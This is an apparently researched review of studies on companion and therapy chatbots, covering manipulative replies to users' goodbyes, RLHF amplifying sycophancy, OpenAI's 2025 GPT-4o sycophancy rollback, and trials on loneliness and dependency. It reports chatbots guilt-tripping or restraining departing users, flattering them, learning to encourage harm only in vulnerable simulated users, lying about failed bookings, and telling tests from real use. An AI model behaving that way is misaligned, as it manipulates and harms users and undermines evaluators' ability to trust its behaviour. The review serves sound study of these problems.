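| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
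| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective one added only about 82 seconds, though the paper's headline figure is a rise in engagement of up to 14 times. That tactic had an obvious advantage because it mentioned one more thing, and almost anyone would ask what it was. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

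Statistical tests linked the extra messages people sent to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. These findings undermine the assumption behind Chai's reward model, which would have counted all of those answers as successes.

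Some of the replies can be read more kindly. A friendly host might say "You're leaving already?", and replies of this kind, categorized as premature exit, were the most common. Excluding them, about a quarter of goodbyes to the five apps would still have drawn a manipulative reply. The example of the grabbed arm came from role play, and the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. On apps where users write the characters, a character's creator may have wanted a possessive boyfriend. This explanation fits Replika less well, because it offers a single companion and markets it as caring.

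De Freitas and colleagues left open whether the apps resisted goodbyes because of training, instructions written by developers or something nobody planned. Revenue alone does not explain the pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed ads, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates among the five apps and Chai had the lowest. Chai also had the best-documented training for engagement, so a company can pursue engagement without using this tactic.

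The risk of losing annoyed customers might push companies to drop crude manipulative tactics but keep the one that works best. In a last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye and the chatbot's reply, and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for emotional neglect and 74 for restraint. The promise of one more thing averaged 43, no worse than neutral. Participants were judging a fictional app, though, and people who use a companion every day may react differently.

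### Products designed to let people go

Flourish shows that a companion can simply say goodbye. A result of none in 200 means that its true rate in conversations like these is probably below 1.5 percent. The app focuses on mental health, its maker is a public benefit corporation (a company whose legal purpose includes some public good as well as profit), and it sold no premium extras at the time of the study. Any of these could explain the result, and we can't separate them with only one such app in the sample.

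Slingshot AI describes its therapy chatbot, Ash, in similar terms. Co-founder Neil Parikh says in Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* that Ash challenges users when necessary and ends a session when they appear to have made enough progress. He says the company does not want to build "your best friend or your companion", and that Ash should help people build relationships in the real world. If Ash works that way, it differs from companion apps in the respect that matters for dependency.

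This is the company's own description, and the outside studies of therapy chatbots that Tech Brew cites did not include Ash. Researchers could test it cheaply by saying goodbye to Ash 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did with other apps, or by playing a user who has recovered but keeps coming back for reassurance. A single session that ends on time would not be enough to confirm it, because a user could immediately open another.

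Ash also learns from feedback on its conversations with users. Such training can reward responses that help users make progress, but it can also reward responses that users simply like, and Tech Brew does not report which signals Slingshot chose. Ash was free at launch, after investors had put in $93 million, and Slingshot planned to charge for it later. A subscription would give the company the usual financial reason to keep customers who have recovered.

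Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, shows how hard it can be to fund a more medical approach. Its replies followed scripts based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and its maker sought approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that this was mainly because the FDA's requirements were costly and difficult to meet.

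By that account, low use did not cause Woebot's closure, so the closure does not prove that a therapy chatbot needs heavy use to survive. But a company must pay for trials and approval before it can earn anything from an approved treatment. The maker of a general assistant or companion app does not have to pay for these and can charge for subscriptions at once. Employers and insurers could pay for a tool that people use briefly and then leave. When the contract comes up for renewal, though, they may well ask how many people used it, which would again give the company a reason to increase engagement.

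### Selling "therapy" in the App Store

Many smaller companies avoid the cost of approval by advertising therapy while denying in the small print that they provide it. In March KFF Health News found about 45 "AI therapy" apps in Apple's App Store. One of them, OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, has had more than 100,000 downloads. Its privacy policy says the app does not provide medical advice, diagnosis or treatment and does not replace professional care. The company's executives do not think this is confusing, because the app contains disclaimers.

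Other apps make claims without evidence. One offers "immediate help during panic attacks", and another claims to relieve anxiety and stress 2.3 times faster, without specifying what it is faster than. Wright told KFF Health News that anyone can claim to give therapy, because the term has no legal protection. Nevada, Illinois and California have begun to change this by passing laws that forbid apps from describing their chatbots as therapists.

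These products are often expensive for software but still cost much less than therapy. One app charged $690 for a year, which would buy fewer than five therapy sessions at $150 each. Customers pay an annual fee up front, so a misleading product name may earn these companies more than a chatbot that encourages dependence.

The apps can also profit from what users disclose. Several makers stated in their App Store listings that they did not track personal data or share it with advertisers, but their privacy policies described doing so. Two makers told KFF Health News that the policies were mistaken and promised to correct them. Tim Rubin, the founder of Wellness AI, said he much preferred subscriptions to advertising, but that an investor had advised him not to rule out ads because the data was the most valuable thing about such an app. Pressure from investors may lead a founder to abandon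 such a preference, and clients would have no way of knowing.

Fifteen of the apps were listed as suitable for four-year-olds, and another eleven for children aged 12 and over. These ratings show that children face few barriers to downloading a product sold as therapy, though they don't show how many children do.

### From a longer chat to harm

A therapist may also tell a client who wants to end therapy that they are leaving too soon. The studies of therapists' pay did not record such conversations, so the evidence on this one point is better for companion apps than for therapists. Researchers can repeat the farewell audit whenever a company changes its model, and a regulator could use it to check a promise like Slingshot's.

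It is much harder to show that a manipulative reply harms a user. The people in the experiments had no history with the chatbot, and the researchers paid them to take part. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find "I exist solely for you" impossible to resist, or might have learned to ignore it. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure psychological harm, and they call for research on adolescents and on people who rely on these apps for support.

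Lawsuits address harm more directly. People have filed at least a dozen against OpenAI over deaths or serious injuries, according to KFF Health News, and Character.ai and Google are settling others. Plaintiffs can seek internal records that outside auditors never see, such as those showing what a company trained its model to do and what it knew about the risks. But a lawsuit's claims are unproven when it is filed, and the case may settle without establishing what caused the harm.

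A convincing test would randomly assign real users to versions of an app with and without these tactics, then track their mood, their friendships and their ability to stop using the app. Chai had most of what this requires in its thirty-day trial, which randomly assigned more than 10,000 new users to each group, but the company recorded only how long they talked, how often they rejected a reply and whether they came back.

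## Tests of sycophancy in chatbot replies

Chai deliberately trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, but sycophancy can arise even when everyone involved is trying to make a chatbot helpful. Developers train most chatbots partly on people's judgments of which replies are better, and those judgments can favour agreement.

### How a slight preference grows

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each reply, and then train the chatbot to write replies that score well.

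In the most common version, the scores predict people's choices like this:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user writes that their sister has not answered a message for two days and must hate them. Reply A offers reassurance: "That sounds so painful. You deserve better." Reply B challenges the conclusion: "Two days isn't long. What else could explain it?" If 55 out of 100 people prefer A, the reward model will score A about 0.2 higher than B, because the formula converts a score difference of 0.2 into a 55 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply.

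Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the last step does to a preference like this. In an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect training:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(β × score difference)

Here β is how hard the training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If the chatbot gave each reply half the time before training, the results are:

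| β | Share of replies that reassure |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

With strong enough training, a chatbot almost always reassures users, even though 45 out of 100 people preferred a reply that challenged them. Chai's method of choosing among four possible replies can have a similar effect. If half of all possible replies reassure and the reward model always scores those higher, users will see a reassuring reply 94 percent of the time.

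Real training is more complicated because developers also reward accuracy and safety. The effect also depends on how often the chatbot reassured this user before training. If it did so only 1 percent of the time, a β of 5 would raise that to less than 3 percent. Developers can also subtract points for agreeing with a false belief, but they first need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which can be hard because mild endorsement can look very much like neutrality.

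This calculation does not include the maker's income, so training a free academic tool on users' ratings would also push it towards pleasing them, and a free tool built on a commercial model could inherit the same tendency. A chatbot that agrees with whatever users say is unlikely to tell them that they no longer need it, although sycophancy is not the same as dependency.

### Do people prefer agreement?

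The calculation assumes that people tend to prefer reassurance, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons of replies that Anthropic had used to train helpful assistants. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs, but they also preferred truthful ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested what reward models had learned from preference data. For each factual question, they added a user who believed a wrong answer, then generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Even so, a version of the chatbot fully trained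 on preferences was more sycophantic across all the questions combined than the version without that training. The test used only questions with known answers, which personal problems such as a quarrel with a sister usually lack.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), examined a wider range of conversations and separated justified from unjustified agreement. In three collections of human comparisons, people more often preferred the more agreeable reply, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right.

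For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the preference for agreement differed sharply across the three collections. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points. Crowdworkers who imagined that they had written the questions favoured it by 3.4 points. In a collection designed to reflect diverse values, raters from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

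Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the message and rates the reply, because people who hold a misconception will prefer answers that confirm it. The figure from Chatbot Arena fits this, though the collections also differ in many other ways. This would matter for therapy because someone who rates a chatbot's advice about their own marriage is judging a reply to their own account of it.

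Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers used the rules to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which then agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than a copy trained to be unsupportive. The average difference was 3 points across 20 values that the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, supportiveness is one of the first values a therapy tool's designer would ask for.

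### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, by combining several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of what went wrong. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means a reply was bad, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user also made the sycophancy worse.

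OpenAI's standard pre-release test results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI also gave the new version, which staff called HH, to a small number of users in a live test. These users returned more often, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the users also preferred HH's replies.

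The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH, a version of the chatbot, was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI's release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious problems, saying the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

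In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change might reduce crude flattery, but someone who depends on a chatbot could remain satisfied with it for years.

The rollback did not end ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI returned ChatGPT to a March version called GG, which it kept because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The April changes therefore can't fully explain the sycophancy.

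Neither of OpenAI's accounts suggests that anyone wanted to make users dependent. The flattery came from training, and although staff had noticed it, OpenAI released the model partly because test users preferred it and kept returning. A developer with no revenue would have had less reason to base that decision on return visits, although academic teams also like to see people use what they build.

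OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some people found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let customers choose a "friendly" personality. So a company that has reduced sycophancy may face pressure from customers to bring some of it back.

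### Training on simulated users

A few months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported simulations of what training on users' ratings could do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

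In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use, theft or violence. When every user rated encouragement highly, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give it, and sometimes advised users on how to go ahead. The researchers chose the ratings, so this result mainly shows how quickly new training can override a model's earlier safety training.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of users reward harmful replies. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or "overdependent on the chatbot therapist", while the others seemed independent. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when it was not told that these users were gullible.

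Selective flattery is harder to detect in a safety check of a therapy tool than uniform flattery, because nearly every conversation would look fine. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2 percent were vulnerable scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even at up to 75 percent of the training data, improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm.

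Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it could also backfire. In a separate setting, the chatbot had learned to lie to users about failed travel bookings. With the filter, it talked users out of booking instead.

These results are from 2024 and a model that is now obsolete, although the researchers also found harmful behaviour in larger models of the time. The users were simulated, and each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply. Training became unstable when the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns. The ChatGPT update has since shown that real users' ratings can make a widely used product more sycophantic. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable people, as the simulated therapist did.

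### What practitioners saw

Therapists and counsellors have also judged chatbots' replies directly. The longest of these studies is *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues. From May 2023 to October 2024, seven trained peer counsellors wrote instructions to make models follow cognitive behavioural therapy, then tested them in 110 sessions about their own problems. They used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. Three licensed psychologists reviewed a further 27 sessions, which were simulated.

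The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, including reinforcing users' harmful beliefs. In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot acknowledged her pain and called it a heavy burden. All three psychologists thought the chatbot had made things worse by supporting the belief instead of questioning it. The judgment is debatable, since the chatbot called the belief a "feeling" and reflecting a client's feelings is a normal part of therapy. A therapist might well start the same way and question the belief later.

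Besides flattering clients, chatbots lectured them, offered solutions before clients could find their own, and sometimes suggested that clients were causing their own distress. A chatbot that tells people what to do may encourage them to rely on it even if it never flatters them.

The researchers took clients' messages from old conversations with human counsellors and asked a model to write the next reply, so the psychologists did not see how a client would have responded to the chatbots. The paper does not compare the models' replies with the counsellors' own.

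For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025), researchers sent two scripted scenarios to seven chatbots in May 2024: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Replika, Pi, Character.ai and Chai. Seventeen licensed therapists typed their own replies to the same messages, then reviewed the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which chatbot was which.

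The first two columns of figures show how often, on average, each group made a given kind of remark. The last two adjust for reply length.

| Kind of remark | Therapists | Chatbots | Therapists, per 1,000 words | Chatbots, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 2.4 |
| Making a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Affirming the client | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
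| Reassuring the client | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The chatbots affirmed clients almost three times as often, but they also wrote 3.6 times as many words. For their length, they affirmed clients slightly less than the therapists did. Their greater use of reassurance holds up better, though it rests on very few remarks. By far the clearest difference is that therapists asked more questions. (The therapists may also have written less than they would say aloud in a session.)

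A chatbot that does not ask questions has to accept the user's version of events. In one scenario, Pi told a man caught between his girlfriend and his family that it was unfortunate she had reacted "with anger and threats" and that he deserved someone who respected him. One of the therapists objected that this was risky and possibly unfair to the girlfriend, given how little information the chatbot had.

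Many of the therapists expected people who used chatbots for a long time to become attached to them or too dependent on their advice. The scenarios could not test this prediction because each contained only five or six messages.

In a harsher test, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark played three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked chatbots to support two bad ideas. He tested ChatGPT, Gemini, two companions (Replika and Nomi), two therapist characters on Character.AI, and four bots marketed for therapy (Earkick Panda, Abby, Talkie and Life Coach Robin). *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) names these products but not the model versions or the dates of the tests.

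The bots endorsed the ideas in about a third of cases. Clark gives the total as 19 out of 60, but the figures by bot and by idea both add up to 20. ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one idea each, the four therapy bots averaged 1.5, and Nomi endorsed five. With so few products of each type, these results are weak evidence about companion apps or therapy tools in general.

The bots most often supported the idea closest to dependency, a depressed 15-year-old girl's wish to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Nine of the ten bots approved, with praise such as "mature" and "bold", and some offered to draft letters to persuade her parents. All ten opposed another teenager's plan to try cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. The bots seem to have detected familiar dangers much better than the danger of relying on chatbots.

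Clark praised the bots for being supportive and pressed them for a clear answer, as a real teenager might. Several objected at first but then gave in. Clark did not test human therapists, assuming that any competent one would reject all six ideas.

### Newer models

Developers now test for some of these problems themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations.

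OpenAI also introduced a test of *emotional reliance*, in which a language model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A reply could pass and still give a user another reason to come back, because the test covers only content that OpenAI forbids.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found GPT-5 significantly better than its predecessor in simulated mental health crises, but found that it still had trouble responding well when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

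Anthropic found in a 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a new model) that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise. Reducing flattery can evidently make a model a little too negative, which would also be a fault in a therapist.

In broader sets of tests that included users' wellbeing, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and described Claude Mythos 5.1's results as mixed compared with Mythos 5's. These summaries combine wellbeing with matters such as misuse and bias, so they do not show whether the models became better or worse at discouraging reliance.

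Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that even if its alignment tests reveal no failures, the model may not be reliable in every setting.

In a study published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4, with 3,298 messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent, and some of the Claude models were close to zero. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to anyone building a therapy tool. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, and the researchers tested no companion apps or purpose-built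 therapy tools.

Every model agreed more often when it first received a short profile that matched the user. The average increase was 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. A chatbot that remembers its users, as a therapist would, may therefore become less likely to correct them. Models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement, who may be the ones who most need a challenge. The average rate was 34 percent for these users, compared with 14 percent for the most open users.

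The messages were artificial and designed to tempt chatbots into sycophancy, so the rates don't represent ordinary use. Each test also ended after a single reply, so it would miss a habit like the one Lipson's anxious emailer had.

Longer tests could catch some of this. A simulated user could return with the same worry ten times, and researchers could check whether the chatbot points out the pattern. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University who worked on another comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the newer model could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. But even a long test measures only what a model says, so researchers have to follow people over time to learn whether they rely on the chatbot more after six months.

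## Controlled experiments with people using chatbots

Most randomised trials of chatbots have followed people for two to eight weeks. That is too short to show whether someone could give up a chatbot after years of use, but attachment can begin sooner. Random assignment also deals with a problem in much of the other evidence, that unhappy people may use chatbots more.

### A therapy chatbot with nothing to sell

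Nobody sells Therabot, so it comes close to the ideal case in the incentive argument. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) reported a trial of Therabot, the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave Therabot to 106 participants and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

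For four weeks the app prompted users every day, and they could also talk to it whenever they liked. For the next four weeks it sent no prompts, but users could still start conversations.

According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by 51 percent on average among users with depression and by 31 percent among those with anxiety. Concern about weight and body image fell by 19 percent among users at risk of an eating disorder. These figures compare users with their own condition at the start. People often join a trial when they feel worst, so some would have improved without Therabot. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it get no treatment.

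Users spent an average of six hours with Therabot over the eight weeks, or about 45 minutes a week. They rated their alliance with it, meaning their trust in it and sense of working together, about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. The researchers took the ratings of human therapists from other studies, and nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist.

The trial did not measure dependency. *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025), Awesome Capital's repost of a Medscape report, lists measures of symptoms, alliance and satisfaction, along with message counts. The alliance ratings can't substitute for a measure of dependency, because Geurtzen and colleagues found only a modest link between dependency and a good bond with the therapist.

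Some users seemed to become attached. They often started conversations themselves, and the trial's senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, told Dartmouth that he had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Nobody stood to make money from this attachment. More reassuringly, users were still doing better at eight weeks, a month after the prompts had stopped. But they still had the app, so the trial does not show how they would have coped without it.

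Researchers also checked Therabot's conversations and were ready to step in if a user was in danger. They warn in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees it. A free chatbot without staff would, like Therabot, have no sales motive, but its users would lack this protection.

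### Small benefits and single sessions

Other therapy chatbots have had more modest results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants. The average benefit was 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66 percent of the comparison group. Across eight studies of anxiety, with 1,161 participants, the benefit was close to zero.

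A chatbot can also help people who use it only once. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that encouraged people to rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, 173 participants completed a distress questionnaire. Scores had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

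The control group improved almost three quarters as much, so most of the improvement came with the passage of time. The one-month comparison was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned the trial around it. Still, people have little chance to form a habit in one session.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Shi and colleagues' figures on whether people would rather confide in a human or an AI come from a four-week trial of ChatGPT by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's main results. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

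Fang and colleagues varied how participants communicated with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and what they talked about (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked). This made nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

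In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version reported that voice chatbots seemed at first to ease loneliness.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not decide how much anyone used it. Suppose someone has just moved to a new city and talks to ChatGPT for an hour every night. The chatbot may be keeping them from making friends, or they may be using it because they have no friends there yet. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it as a companion were also more dependent on it. Here too, either could have caused the other.

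The lack of significant effects also doesn't show that using a chatbot has no effect, because everyone in the trial used one and there were no non-users to compare them with. The engaging voice was the condition closest to a chatbot designed to keep people using it. Fang and colleagues' result suggests that a livelier voice alone does not make people much more dependent within a month, but about 327 people had each version, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

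### Trials of loneliness in 2026

A larger French trial did compare more use with less. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that 12,365 people took part.

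People in the first group found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers had allowed for the possibility that the conversations would instead help people cope and make them more sociable.

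The effects may be small. The researchers planned for 8,000 completed responses, with which they expected to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, too small to notice in a single person. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving someone "slightly less inclined" to go out or call a friend.

The chatbot may not be the only cause. The control group had no daily task, and thinking about personal problems every day might make people feel worse even if they only wrote in a diary. The researchers did not read the conversations, and they relied on participants to report how often they talked to the AI. They also planned to ask how much people would have to be paid to give up AI for a week. That is a closer measure of dependency than loneliness is, although someone who uses AI for work could also put a high price on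 it.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a press release from the University of British Columbia, describes a Canadian trial in which researchers assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a student they did not know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

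Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but it did not reduce loneliness any more than the journal did. It expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were less likely to offer it support in return. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it.

The researchers also followed the students for a week after the task ended, according to Metko's summary of the study in the newsletter BrainPost. Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, reports that 14 percent of students kept chatting with Sam, while 33 percent kept texting their human partner. Most students therefore stopped using a free, endlessly supportive chatbot, at least among those with plenty of other people to talk to. Some of the few who continued may have been becoming dependent,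 or they may have just liked it.

Some experiments have been more favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), reached a much more positive conclusion about companion apps than De Freitas's later study of farewells. One experiment in the published version (2026) found that a companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to another person. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* also describes a favourable result with students.

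These findings do not necessarily conflict with the French ones. Someone can feel less lonely after a conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month if they have seen less of their friends. The Canadian researchers also point out that chatbots may help isolated people, such as some older adults, more than they help students.

### Making a chatbot seek a relationship

In the experiment that bears most directly on dependency, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, and used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can modify. The study is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

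Telling a model to be friendly is an unreliable way to control an experiment, because users can tell it to stop. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the numbers the model computes while it writes. They found a pattern in these numbers, called a *steering vector*, that made replies warmer and more personal, and they added more or less of it:

steered state = ordinary state + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1, it is very sociable, expressing emotions and claiming to have had experiences. At λ = −1, it is cold and formal. The researchers created five versions between these extremes, and a separate test with 297 people confirmed that the versions differed as intended and still wrote coherently.

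They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned half of the conversations to emotional and personal matters and half to British politics. A further 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

The table shows the average difference between the warm versions (λ above zero) and the cold ones (λ below zero). All measures run from 0 to 100.

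| Measure | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot between conversations | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Users soon began to tire of the warm versions, which they found 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions. Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* more of it, and in addiction people may go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues think they saw a mild form of this.

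The researchers classed 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because over the month these people came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder when conversations ended. Giving people a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one raised this share from about 21 to 25 percent. The share was about nine points higher among people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one.

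This definition of dependency is loose, because ratings vary for many reasons and some people would fit the pattern by chance. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more convincing, because chance and the approaching loss should have affected both groups alike.

Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time at the end of the study saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44 percent did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation. Some may just have been polite, but those who said goodbye had also reported more sadness when conversations ended, at 66 points compared with 36 for those who did not.

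Warm chatbots lifted users' mood a little after each conversation, but the effect shrank over time, and after four weeks the chatbots had made no detectable difference to emotional health or loneliness. People assigned to emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, and the politics group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better. The French trial did find harm, but neither team tested a chatbot designed for therapy.

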